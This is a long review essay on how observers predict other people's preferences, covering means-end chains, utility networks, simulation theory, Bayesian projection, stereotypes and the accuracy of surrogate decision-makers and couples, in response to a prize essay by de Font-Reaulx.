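Consumer researchers have been collecting chains of reasons, which they call means-end chains, since the 1980s. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed that people choose a product for its attributes, want those attributes for their consequences, and want the consequences because they serve personal values. A buyer might want boots with thick soles to keep her feet dry, and want dry feet so that she can enjoy long walks.

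To find such chains, they use an interview method called laddering, in which the interviewer repeatedly asks "why is it important to you that…" until the person has no further reason to give (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021, *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited*). Hume imagined much the same conversation about exercise, health and pain.

Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), in *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, used a written version with 51 marketing students at an American university. The students gave up to four reasons for wanting to lose weight, then said why each reason mattered, and then why that answer mattered. Judges sorted the answers into twelve goals. Getting slimmer and being healthy were nearly always means to other goals, while happiness and a long life were nearly always ends. Self-esteem, which came up most often,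 was a means about as often as an end.

The students' reasons also had a lot in common. Of the 132 possible links from one of the twelve goals to another, 17 made up 72% of the links the students drew. An observer who knew those 17 could make a good guess at why another student at the same university wanted to be thinner. Two people can have the same goals but connect them differently, and Pieters and colleagues report that the links helped them work out how much students cared about losing weight, beyond what they could learn from the goals alone.

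This is some evidence that people see their own wants as means and ends, but the method may make the structure look tidier than it is. The questionnaire had boxes joined by arrows, which could lead students to write a chain even if they had never thought of one. Pieters and colleagues also ranked the goals from concrete to abstract using the same answers they then tested for a hierarchy, so some of the hierarchy they found was bound to appear. They didn't use anyone's chain to predict a preference about something new.

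Gaps in a chain are hard to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam, who interviewed 31 banana farmers in Uganda, imagine two groups of farmers who want to use less pesticide. One group says this saves money and is better for their health, while the other mentions only the money. The farmers who leave out health may care less about it, may not know that pesticides can harm them, or may farm organically and never think about pesticides.

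Which explanation is right matters a lot to an observer using de Font-Reaulx's formula. Farmers who care little about health would have a small V(*x*), while farmers who don't know the danger would see no difference between P(*x* | *o*) and P(*x* | ¬*o*). Neither group would now pay for a protective mask. But if a doctor explained the danger, the farmers who hadn't known about it would probably want one, and the others might not. An interviewer can't tell the two groups apart without asking separately about what they believe.

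Kilwinger and van Dam say that means-end research still lacks a clearly specified theory. The research produces maps of which reasons people link together, but these maps don't show how strongly someone wants the goal at the top or how much of that value passes down to the means at the bottom.

### Drawing preferences as a network

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a more mathematical version of the idea in the late 1990s. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013, online copy) starts from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what. In the standard example, a burglary or an earthquake can set off a house alarm, and the alarm can lead two neighbours, John and Mary, to phone the owner. Specifying the probability of every combination of these five events would take 31 separate numbers without the diagram, but only ten with it,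 because each neighbour's call depends only on the alarm.

Shoham wanted a similar shortcut for preferences. People draw Bayesian networks by thinking about causes, and he replaced causes with purposes. In his example, a person loves art and a particular BMW motorcycle. The love of art gives value to visiting a museum and owning a de Kooning painting. The love of the motorcycle gives value to owning one and reading a magazine about dirt bikes. Since the painting and the motorcycle cost money, the wish to own them gives value to money.

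An observer can use the diagram to decide which information would be useful. Someone who already knows that this person wants to buy the motorcycle would learn nothing more about how much she values money by finding out how much she loves motorcycles. The diagram covers only what she wants, and whether she ever goes to the museum may depend on things unrelated to her preferences.

Shoham also describes how to revise an estimate of someone's preferences after learning another of their preferences. He distinguishes between asking how much John would like beef as a main course if he had salmon mousse to start, and asking how much he would like it if he turned out to be a vegetarian. Earlier work on utility had mostly studied facts like the mousse, which is part of the meal. Learning that John is a vegetarian tells the observer about his preferences, so it changes the estimate without changing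 the meal.

He works out such a revision for someone who cares only about owning three cars, and who gets 70% of her satisfaction from a Ford, 20% from a Maserati and 10% from a Rolls-Royce. If an observer learns that she takes no pleasure in British cars, the Rolls-Royce drops out and the Ford's share rises to 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 78%. The same calculation is used to revise a probability on new evidence.

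Shoham's networks don't represent the person's beliefs. An arrow from art to the museum means that she wants the museum visit for the sake of art, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to enjoy the exhibition. Shoham sketches a way to connect a network of preferences to a network of probabilities, but leaves most of it to future work. De Font-Reaulx starts with the beliefs. His arrows represent what Miriam thinks causes what, and his formula uses the strength of those beliefs to calculate how much one outcome matters for the sake of another.

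John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher and one of the contest judges, took this structure to be the main point of de Font-Reaulx's prize essay. He thought a layered representation of ultimate and instrumental values might be more useful than a flat list of preferences, just as a Bayesian network is more useful than a flat table of probabilities. He found the idea interesting and new to him, but said the essay did little to develop it technically. A reader of the announcement then pointed to Shoham's papers. Wentworth's criticism largely applies to the later workshop paper too, because its appendix has a formula but no procedure for finding out which arrows a given person's network should contain.

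### Do observers reason in this way?

Even if people's preferences have this structure, observers might predict them in some other way. The game-show study by Houlihan and colleagues is relevant because it follows observers as they infer the preferences behind a choice, then use those preferences to predict a reaction they haven't seen.

Online participants inferred a player's preferences from a single choice. They learned the size of the pot and whether the player had split or stolen, then rated how much the player cared about money, about not getting more than the other player, and about not getting less. They also rated how much the player wanted other people to believe that the player put other things above money, didn't want to take advantage of the opponent, and didn't want to be taken advantage of, and how confident the player was that the opponent would split. Participants thought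 that players who split cared less about money than players who stole, and more about not taking advantage of the opponent. The computer model worked backwards from the same choice and produced very similar results.

Houlihan and colleagues showed 554 other participants a clip of two players negotiating on the show, then a series of games with pots from $2 to $207,365. For each game, the participants saw a photograph of a player and both players' choices, and rated how strongly that player would feel each of twenty emotions when the result came out. The researchers used the ratings to train the model to relate each emotion word to preferences. The trained model predicts, for instance, that players feel more gratitude when an opponent could have kept money from them and chose not to.

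They then tested the model on ratings from another 1,512 people, who saw twenty invented players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as a software engineer at Google. The model's predictions scored 0.854 for agreement with the participants' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.762 when the researchers stopped the model from inferring anything from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when they removed every preference except the one for money. With only that preference, the model could not explain, for example, why participants expected a player who split and won half the pot to be about as joyful as one who stole and won all of it.

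The drop from 0.854 to 0.762 is fairly small because anyone can predict a good deal from the result alone. Winners are happier than losers, whatever they chose and why. A sharper test is how well each version of the model predicts the differences between a particular player and players in general. Participants thought, for instance, that the software engineer cared more about not being cheated than a city council member did, and they expected him to feel more envy if he split and the other player stole. The full model scored 0.439 on this test, compared with 0.089 for the version that inferred nothing from the choice and 0.116 for the version with only money.

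Different people rated the preferences and the emotions, so participants weren't just keeping their own answers consistent. The results therefore suggest that people use what they think someone wants to predict how that person will react. In an early outline of the work, *A generative model of people's intuitive theory of emotions*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the game's result as a new situation for the player, which makes the task sound much like de Font-Reaulx's.

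This task is easier, though. Players know the four possible results before they choose, so none is an outcome they have never considered. The observer also doesn't have to work out what a result would lead to. The engineer supposedly dislikes the result itself, being left with nothing while the opponent takes the pot, whereas a scorpion matters to the cousin, on de Font-Reaulx's account, because of what it might do next.

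### Are human values too complex for this?

De Font-Reaulx accepts that people value many different things, but he denies that human values are *irreducibly* complex. He is arguing against the view that people value so many unrelated things that it is very hard to predict the rest of someone's values from a sample. He considers this view widespread in AI safety research and cites a 2007 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for it.

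His argument works well against one version of the view, but people could have hundreds of unrelated intrinsic preferences and still have millions of instrumental ones that follow from them. No simple principle would let an observer predict that a particular woman will care about the survival of the tiger. But an observer who learns that she does can predict that she will dislike poaching, worry about logging in tiger habitat and welcome a new nature reserve. The variety of things people care about therefore doesn't mean that an observer must learn about each of them separately.

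The argument is weaker against the claim that too much would remain to be learned. Shoham notes that one can always rebuild a person's utilities from a set of basic factors whose contributions add up. For outcomes that differ in thirty yes-or-no features, this could take as few as thirty factors or around a billion. With a billion, the observer would do just as well to ask about every outcome. So even if preferences have some structure, we can't conclude from this alone that a small sample is enough. That depends on how many intrinsic preferences people have and how much these vary from person to person, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't estimate either.

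De Font-Reaulx claims overwhelming support from neuroscience, where many studies explain motivation as the brain's calculation of expected value in a common currency. These studies support his claim that people have instrumental preferences more than his claim that others can predict them, because a brain could calculate expected value from inputs that nobody else can discover. A defender could reply that the basic rewards behind these calculations may be few, even though people end up wanting many things. But the most obvious short list is pleasure and pain, and de Font-Reaulx himself says that this suggestion has turned out to be empirically implausible.

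### When a person's preferences conflict

When an outcome is good for some of the things a person cares about and bad for others, predicting her preference also requires knowing how much each one matters to her. Suppose the woman offered the drug that removes the need for sleep values the extra hours at 30 and giving up her bed at −15. She also thinks there is a 5% chance of an illness she rates at −400, which adds −20. The total is −5, so she would refuse. If she valued the extra hours at 40, the total would be +5, and she would accept.

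An observer could know all of her concerns and all of her beliefs about the drug and still not know whether she would take it, because the observer would also need to know how she weighs one concern against another. A diagram of means and ends doesn't include these weights unless someone adds them as numbers.

The weights matter whenever the sum has both large positive and large negative terms, but they hardly matter for a catastrophe that destroys a city, because every large term is negative.

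A reasonable reply is that the formula has a place for the weights, since it measures everything on one scale, and an observer can estimate them from the target's past choices. If the woman has often given up sleep to finish a novel, and has turned down well-paid overtime to have a free evening, an observer has some idea of how much she values her time. Predicting her preference would take both methods, with inverse decision-making supplying the weights and her beliefs about the drug connecting them to a choice she has never faced.

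The reply assumes that the weights stay the same from one situation to another, and they may not. In *Expected Utility Networks*, La Mura and Shoham (2013) compare two ways in which a person might value health and wealth. Here are their figures, with 1 standing for having neither:

| | Neither | Wealth only | Health only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Person B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

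While A and B are poor, becoming healthy is worth 2 points to each, so an observer could not tell them apart. If both were rich, it would be worth 4 points to A and still 2 to B. An observer who had estimated A's weights while she was poor would predict 2 points after she became rich, which is half the true value.

De Font-Reaulx's formula has the same limitation, because it adds up the impact on each consequence separately. An outcome that made A both healthy and wealthy would raise her utility from 1 to 6, a gain of 5, but adding the separate gains from health and wealth gives only 3. La Mura and Shoham suspect that relying on addition is one reason earlier attempts to break preferences into parts, including Shoham's own, had trouble simplifying decisions. They propose multiplying instead, which suits A, since health triples her utility whether or not she has money, but doesn't suit B.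 An observer would need to know which rule, if either, describes the target, and the target's choices in familiar circumstances may not reveal it.

### Is the scorpion prediction a derivation at all?

The cousin might just be afraid of scorpions. Plenty of people would recoil from one even with its sting removed, and some don't like looking at a dead one behind glass. In the formula, a direct aversion like this belongs in r(*o*), and the observer would only have to know that most people feel this way, without reasoning about health. Many other predictions that look like derivations could also come from knowing what most people feel.

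One way to find out would be to change the target's beliefs. If the cousin dislikes the scorpion only for what it might do, then learning that it can't sting should remove the dislike. If he still wants it out of the room, at least part of his aversion is direct. Observers' predictions about this change would show how they reason. Those who reason from the cousin's health should predict that he will relax when he hears the news, while those who rely on how people generally feel about scorpions may predict that he won't.

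Miriam's vaccine is a better example for de Font-Reaulx than the scorpion, because the direct reaction and the derived preference conflict. Hardly anyone enjoys an injection, so an observer who considered only how people feel about needles would predict that she doesn't want the vaccine. Considering the flu would lead the observer to predict that she does. Carbon monoxide is useful for a similar reason. It has no colour or smell, so people can't instinctively dislike its presence, yet anyone would predict that a stranger who knows what it does would not want it in the bedroom.

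These cases make it unlikely that observers only consult a list of common aversions, but they don't prove that observers work through the target's reasons each time. Someone predicting whether Miriam will want the vaccine could ignore her beliefs about the flu and recall that most of her colleagues get it every autumn. Or the observer could imagine being offered the vaccine, notice wanting it, and assume that Miriam would too.

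## When do people rely on their own tastes or on knowledge of people in general?

An observer can imagine being offered the same vaccine as Miriam, or recall how many other people get one, without any evidence of what Miriam has wanted or chosen before. The observer can therefore also use both methods to predict a complete stranger's preferences.

### Imagining oneself in the other person's place

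In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed that people understand each other largely by imagination. According to their simulation theory, an observer pretends to have the target's beliefs and desires, decides as if the choice were her own, and expects the target to decide the same way. To predict whether Macron's cousin wants a scorpion in the bedroom, she imagines finding one in her own and notices that she would want it gone, without needing to know why.

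The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the rival view, called "theory-theory", that people apply a theory of how minds work. On this view, according to the review *Social learning through prediction error in the brain*, children are like scientists who collect data about other people and test predictions against it. An adult with such a theory knows that people avoid what they believe will hurt them, and concludes that the cousin won't want the scorpion. De Font-Reaulx's formula looks like part of such a theory, although an observer could fill in some of its numbers by imagining how she would feel.

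The two views imply different mistakes about novel outcomes. Suppose a man with no fear of heights wants to predict whether a frightened friend will step onto a new glass-floored balcony. If he simulates, he has to pretend to be afraid, and if he does this badly he will predict that the friend will enjoy the view. If he uses a theory, he only needs to know that people with this fear avoid looking down a long drop. But theories have gaps. Few people could state a rule that predicts whether a friend will find a new joke funny, though anyone can hear the joke and notice whether they laugh themselves.

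*Deciding to simulate* (Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth, 2026) reports that current accounts generally combine simulation with general knowledge of human behaviour. Researchers disagree mostly about how much people simulate, and when.

### How can anyone value something new?

An observer can simulate someone's reaction to a novel outcome only if she can react to it herself. It is puzzling how she does this when the outcome is new to her too, because she has no memory of liking or disliking it.

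People may imagine a new experience by combining memories of its parts. Neuroscientists tested this with thirteen odd mixtures of familiar foods, including tea jelly and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. The volunteers tasted the ingredients of two of the mixtures but had never tried the mixtures. Brain cells tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. So if imagining tea jelly uses the same cells as imagining tea, those cells should respond less to imagining tea jelly just after someone has imagined tea than just after they have imagined avocado.

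The researchers found this pattern in 19 volunteers, in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people judge what things are worth, and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. The effect faded after the first third of the session, perhaps because the volunteers had by then formed an impression of tea jelly and no longer had to assemble one. It was also weaker in 19 other people who had tasted each mixture once before the scan.

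These mixtures belong to the second grade of novelty, new combinations of familiar features. It is much less clear what someone without children could combine to imagine having a first child. People can also imagine an experience by combining familiar features and still misjudge its value, as with the oysters and chocolate. On average, volunteers who had tasted the mixtures used in this test and those who hadn't valued them similarly, but many individuals could still have changed their minds after a taste. Since everyone was judging food for themselves, the experiment shows that an observer can have a reaction to something new, but not that she uses it to predict anyone else's.

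### Do biased observers make biased predictions?

Stuchlý and colleagues tested whether people predict others' decisions with their own decision-making. If they do, anything that distorts their own decisions should distort their predictions too.

Participants repeatedly chose between a small sure gain and a gamble on a larger one. In the first stage, some saw mostly attractive gambles and the others saw mostly poor ones. People tend to judge an option against what they have recently seen, so a middling gamble should then look worse to those who had seen mostly attractive ones. In the next stage, everyone saw the same balanced range of gambles and predicted what someone else would choose.

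In one experiment, 266 people predicted how often an average person would gamble. Those who had got used to poor gambles predicted more gambling than the other participants did, as simulation theory implies. In another experiment, 199 people made predictions about two invented characters, one who avoided risk and one who sought it. The bias appeared only in predictions about the character who avoided risk.

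People's own willingness to gamble followed the same pattern. Among participants who had seen good gambles, it correlated with their predictions at 0.42 for the cautious character and 0.09 for the risk-seeker. Among those who had seen poor gambles, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.01. Participants therefore seem to have used their own decision-making for the cautious character and something else for the risk-seeker.

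However, in a control experiment, another 266 people went on choosing for themselves in the second stage, and the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The bias was therefore clearer in predictions than in people's own choices, which is odd if predictions inherit it from those choices. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that people choosing for themselves also tended to stick with whichever option they had been choosing, which worked against the bias.

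A defender of theory-theory could also say that someone who reasons "cautious people turn down poor gambles" still has to judge which gambles are poor, and that the first stage distorted this judgement. But that should have distorted predictions about the risk-seeker too. Stuchlý and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the risk-seeker hard to imagine or relate to, but they didn't ask participants about this. Since both characters were invented, the experiment also can't show whether simulating made predictions more accurate.

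Earlier research reviewed in the paper also supports simulation. People take longer to predict a choice when it would be harder for the target, even if it would be easy for the person predicting. This would be expected if they were going through the decision from the target's point of view.

### What happens in the brain when people choose for others?

Researchers have also used brain scans to test whether people value things for others the same way they value them for themselves. In *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012) measured the patience of 87 people by having them choose between a small sum of money soon and a larger sum later. They paired the ten most patient people with the ten least patient, so that partners would often want different things. Each participant learned the partner's preferences by guessing the partner's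 earlier choices and then seeing the answers. In the scanner, participants made new choices of the same kind, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the partner, who could receive real money as a result.

The researchers analysed 19 of the 20 scans. When participants chose for themselves, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, rose with the difference in value between the option they took and the one they rejected. When they chose for the partner, activity there followed the difference in value that the chosen and rejected options would have had for the partner. Activity in a neighbouring region higher up followed the preferences of whichever person the participant was not choosing for.

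The brain does not seem to have one region for a person's own preferences and another for everyone else's. This fits simulation theory quite well, because the region people use for their own choices also handles somebody else's preferences. The finding also shows that simulating someone isn't the same as assuming they share one's tastes. But activity in the same region doesn't prove that people are imagining anything. A participant could have thought "she never waits a month for a few extra pounds" and used that rule to value the options.

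In *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions* (Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2012), observers had to keep learning about the target. Each time, they saw two patterns, one of which was more likely to pay out, and the prize for each pattern changed every time. They predicted which pattern an earlier participant, really a computer program, had chosen. After each prediction, they saw the program's choice and which pattern had paid out.

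An observer could be surprised by which pattern paid out or by which one the program chose. Suzuki and colleagues scanned 39 people and analysed the results for 36. The model that best fitted their predictions learned from both kinds of surprise. Surprise about the payout correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also responded to such surprises when people played for themselves. Surprise about the program's choice correlated with activity mainly in areas higher up and further to the side. A 2026 review, *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, cites a meta-analysis that also found that the ventromedial region responds to surprising rewards both for oneself and for others.

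Suzuki and colleagues conclude that people use their own way of valuing things to predict others, but also need to correct those predictions by watching what the other person does. For example, 23 of the 36 participants avoided risk when they played for themselves, but their predictions followed the program they were predicting, which was indifferent to risk. In a separate experiment, 22 people also successfully predicted a program that avoided risk.

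In both brain studies, observers had plenty of evidence about the target. Nicolle and colleagues gave it to them in advance, and Suzuki and colleagues gave it after every prediction. The studies show that people can value options according to someone else's preferences once they have learned those preferences, but they can't show how an observer predicts a stranger's reaction to something new, where there is nothing to correct the first guess.

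### Why one's own taste is evidence

Projection means using one's own preferences as evidence of another person's. The psychologists Stephen Hoch and Robyn Dawes argued in the late 1980s that it can be rational, even though it sounds like a failure to notice that people differ.

Suppose an observer tastes a new drink and likes it, but has no idea what anyone else thinks of it. Let θ be the share of people who like the drink. Before she tasted it, she considered every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, so her estimate of θ was 1/2.

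If she is a typical member of the population, the chance that she likes the drink is simply θ. By Bayes' rule, her liking it therefore makes high values of θ more probable in proportion to θ. A share of 80%, for instance, is now four times as probable as a share of 20%. To make the probabilities add up to 1, she has to multiply by 2:

p(θ | she likes it) = 2θ

Her new estimate of the share is the average of θ, weighted by these probabilities:

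∫ θ × 2θ dθ = 2/3, taken from 0 to 1

So she should think the next person has a 2/3 chance of liking the drink. If she had disliked it, the chance would be 1/3.

The size of the change depends on what she believed beforehand. For any starting beliefs, the result is

new estimate = old estimate + (variance of θ) / (old estimate)

where the variance measures how uncertain she was about the share. In the example it is 1/12, so the estimate rises by 1/6. If she had known for certain that exactly half of people like the drink, the variance would be 0 and her own taste would tell her nothing more. If she had thought that either everybody likes it or nobody does, with equal chances, the variance would be 1/4 and her estimate would jump to 1. Projection is therefore most useful where people tend to agree but the observer doesn't know in advance what they agree on. This is one reason it works better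 for pain than for music.

Her own reaction also matters less once she knows how other people reacted. With the same starting beliefs, the estimates are:

| Other people she has asked | How many liked it | Estimate without her own taste | Estimate if she likes it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

An observer counts as one more person in the sample, so she should give her own opinion no more weight than anyone else's, but people often give theirs more. Evidence about the tastes of the person whose preferences she is predicting should reduce that weight further, though some observers in the film experiment by Vélez and colleagues still seemed to rely on their own tastes.

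The argument also assumes that the observer and the target come from the same population. A woman who has drunk black coffee for thirty years learns little from her own reaction to a bitter new drink about whether a six-year-old will like it. If she knows her tastes are unusual, she can't treat herself as a typical adult either.

When the outcome is truly novel, she hasn't tasted the drink and can only imagine it. Suppose her guess about her own reaction has a 70% chance of being right, whether or not she would like the drink. The chance that she imagines liking it is then 0.7θ + 0.3(1 − θ). By the same calculation, imagining that she likes it raises her estimate only from 0.50 to 0.57. Projection still helps, but much less than it would after a sip.

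### Knowledge of people in general

An observer who has no useful reaction of her own, or doesn't trust the one she has, can use what she knows about other people. *Predicting Choice Behavior of Group Members* distinguishes knowledge of a particular person from knowledge of that person's social group. The most useful kind of group knowledge is a base rate, the share of people in a population who hold a given preference. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like, and it may be far from the true base rate.

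Even with accurate base rates, an observer has to decide which population to use. Miriam might be an eighty-year-old retired nurse who lives in a small village. If vaccination rates differ between eighty-year-olds, retired nurses and villagers, the observer's prediction will depend on which group they use. A narrower group, such as retired nurses in their eighties, resembles her more closely, but the observer probably knows fewer of its members.

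Knowledge of people in general also includes which tastes and characteristics tend to go together, so learning one thing about a person changes what an observer expects their other tastes and characteristics to be.

*Incorporating social knowledge structures into computational models* (Frolichs, Rosenblau and Korn, 2022) studied how people use both kinds of knowledge. Participants guessed how strangers had rated themselves from 1 to 8 on sixty traits, such as "polite" and "aggressive". After each guess, they saw the stranger's actual answer. The researchers compared several models of how participants learned.

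In the most detailed models, each answer changes the estimates for every other trait:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × similarity × error

"Similarity" is the correlation between the two traits across people. Suppose a participant guesses 5 for "polite" and the stranger's answer is 8, an error of 3. If the learning rate is 0.5 and the correlation between "polite" and "friendly" is 0.6, the estimate for "friendly" rises by 0.9, although the participant has seen nothing about the stranger's friendliness. The most complete model then combines this estimate with the average person's rating for that trait.

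This model fitted best in two experiments with real strangers, one with 35 participants and one with 59. In another experiment, the researchers made up the strangers' answers so that individual traits no longer went together in the usual way. The 41 participants then seemed to generalize more crudely, treating all the traits within a broad category alike. They still relied on their knowledge of the average person, even though simulations showed that they would have done better to ignore it.

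People also relied on stereotypes. In an experiment about fashion models, 29 participants first described their idea of a typical fashion model. Their ratings were quite different from those of the average student, and the computational model that best explained their later guesses started from this stereotype. Yet the average student was a better guide to the four real fashion models in the experiment. The best strategy tested was to predict from the student averages without learning about the individual at all.

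Personality traits aren't preferences, and you can know that someone is polite but have little idea whether they would take a new drug. Frolichs and colleagues do report that in their earlier work people learned about others' preferences in much the same way, by combining what most people like with feedback about similar items. However, none of the models in these experiments uses the participant's own personality as a starting point, so some participants may have been thinking of themselves when they seemed to be thinking of an average person.

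### Choosing between the two sources

The psychologist Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people project their own tastes onto others who seem similar to them, and use stereotypes for those who don't. This is sensible, since projection is only justified if both people belong to the same population.

Stuchlý and colleagues cite several other studies in which people seem to simulate more when the target is similar to them. Their own evidence is mixed. Participants were on average cautious about gambling, and they used their own decision-making to predict the cautious character but not the risk-seeker, which fits the pattern. But if similarity were the explanation, the most cautious participants should have relied on themselves most when predicting the cautious character, and the researchers found no strong evidence of this in an exploratory analysis. Similarity may matter less than whether people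 can imagine being the target, though the researchers did not measure that.

People also differ in how they see others when they have no specific person in mind. Liu, Ullman and McCoy (2019), in *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, gave 172 people forty choices between a sure $100 and a lottery. For each choice, participants rated which option they preferred and how strongly, then predicted the rating of an average other player. If everyone projected their own preferences onto others, the two ratings would match.

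For 39% of participants, there was no statistically significant difference between how keen they were on risk and how keen they thought others were. 47% thought that others were keener than they were, and 14% thought that others were less keen. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people, on average, think others like risk more or less than they do, and Liu and colleagues point out that an average can hide these individual differences. Participants were fairly consistent across tasks. Those who thought others were keener on the lotteries also tended to say, in a second task, that they would need a bigger prize to like a lottery as much as other people did.

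At least some of these beliefs must have been wrong. On average, the participants preferred the sure $100 to an even chance of $200, but they predicted that the average player would be indifferent. In the second task, they said on average that an even chance would have to pay about $267 to be as attractive to them as $100, but they guessed that $210 would be enough for other people.

The study doesn't show how participants made their predictions. A participant whose two ratings matched might have projected, or might have had good reason to think they were typical. One who gave different ratings might have started from their own preference and then adjusted it, which would still be a form of projection. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change people's own preferences and see whether their predictions changed too, as Stuchlý and colleagues tried to do.

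Choosing between one's own tastes and knowledge of people in general is harder when an outcome has no precedent. Nobody knows what share of people would take a drug that removes the need for sleep, because nobody has been offered one. An observer could use the share who accept other new medicines or the share who say they wish they had more time, but these would probably lead to opposite predictions. She could also imagine taking the drug herself, but she would then have to guess how she would feel about living without sleep.

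## How accurate are people's predictions of each other?

De Font-Reaulx's argument depends on people being good at predicting each other's preferences, but an observer can be accurate without knowing anything about the particular person. If 90% of people share a preference, an observer who always guesses that preference is right 90% of the time, but wrong about everyone who doesn't share it.

To judge a score, we therefore need to know how well a simple rule like this would have done. Researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

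κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the observers' answers would match the targets' after random shuffling, which keeps each group's number of yeses and noes the same. Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than shuffled ones.

A study of hypothetical strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, includes a real case much like the 90% example. Two hundred patients said whether they would want tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment. For each patient, a surrogate, meaning someone who would decide on the patient's behalf, predicted the answer:

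| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts that the patient wants it | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts that the patient refuses it | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met them could have been right 97.5% of the time by always saying "yes". Chance agreement is 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = 0.18.

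That figure is rough because it depends heavily on the five patients who refused, and the surrogates correctly predicted only one of those refusals. But the surrogates also did badly when opinion was divided. Half predicted that the patient would rather join a certain kind of clinical trial than simply take the drug, and half predicted the opposite. Kappa was −0.02, so their predictions were about as accurate as coin tosses.

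### Knowing people and knowing a person

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach pointed out that a single accuracy score mixes several abilities together. An observer may know how people in general feel about various things, or may know how one person differs from the rest. Suppose that Dora rates three outcomes from 0 to 10, and an observer tries to predict her ratings:

| Outcome | Average person's rating | Dora's rating | Observer's prediction |
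|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a £20 note | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| An evening at the opera | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| A scorpion in the bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The observer predicted each item's average rating, yet the predictions correlate at 0.85 with Dora's ratings. To find out whether the observer knows anything about Dora herself, we can subtract the averages from both her ratings and the predictions. Dora's ratings become 0, +4 and 0, while the predictions become 0, 0 and 0, so the observer missed the one item on which Dora differs from the average.

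Most people's confidence that someone wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom comes from knowledge of people in general. If 99 people in 100 don't want one there, an observer who predicts this of everyone is right 99% of the time. De Font-Reaulx would show that he knows about Macron's cousin in particular only if he could tell that this cousin, unlike most people, breeds scorpions and would be pleased to find one.

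Predicting that a stranger wouldn't want scorpions in their bedroom takes little more than knowledge of people in general. That knowledge helps much less when people disagree, as they probably would about a drug that removes the need for sleep.

### Relatives who decide for patients

When patients are too ill to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or adult child. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. This often requires generative theory of mind, since few people have thought in any detail about whether they would want a ventilator after months in a coma.

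In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: a systematic review*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates independently predicted their answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

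Surrogates' average accuracy in predicting patients' answers is better than the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, but its meaning depends on how much the patients agreed with each other. If 68% of patients gave the most common answer to each question, a surrogate who knew nothing about the individual could have scored 68% by always predicting that answer. So the average shows that surrogates often make mistakes, but not how much they know about the people they speak for.

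*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review of research on planning for the loss of mental capacity, reports a similar median accuracy of 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75%. Accuracy varies widely between scenarios. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, which the review includes, surrogates were right 63% of the time overall, but their accuracy ranged from 17% in one scenario to 97% in another. A study's average therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose.

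The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict better if they have talked to the patient about such decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues found that neither earlier discussion nor having been chosen by the patient made surrogates more accurate. The dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which accuracy was 29% higher among those who had discussed the patient's preferences. In the 1997 study, surrogates did better if they had heard the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, earlier research suggests that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

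The 1994 result is a correlation, and families who discuss death may know each other better for other reasons. A conversation could also fail to help. A woman may tell her son that she values both her independence and living as long as possible, but he still has to guess which would matter more to her if she could live only on a ventilator.

These predictions are also hard to score, because nobody can ask a patient in a coma what she wants now. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most studies therefore use hypothetical scenarios. They count a surrogate's prediction as correct if it matches what the patient, while still able to decide, thinks she would want. If she is mistaken about that, a surrogate who disagrees with her may understand her better than she understands herself and still be marked wrong.

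### Couples

Couples have had plenty of chances to learn each other's tastes. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) tested 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, and 20 older couples, together for about 41 years. Everyone rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 small kitchens from 1 to 4, then predicted their partner's ratings. The study used somewhat uncommon items, such as a camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people couldn't simply remember their partner's opinion of each one.

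A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the partner's rating exactly. The results allow a comparison with several simpler strategies:

| Way of predicting a rating | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Giving one's own rating | 34.5% |
| Giving the most common rating for that item | 39.9% |
| What the partners actually predicted | 40.2% |
| What the partners thought they had achieved | 61.7% |

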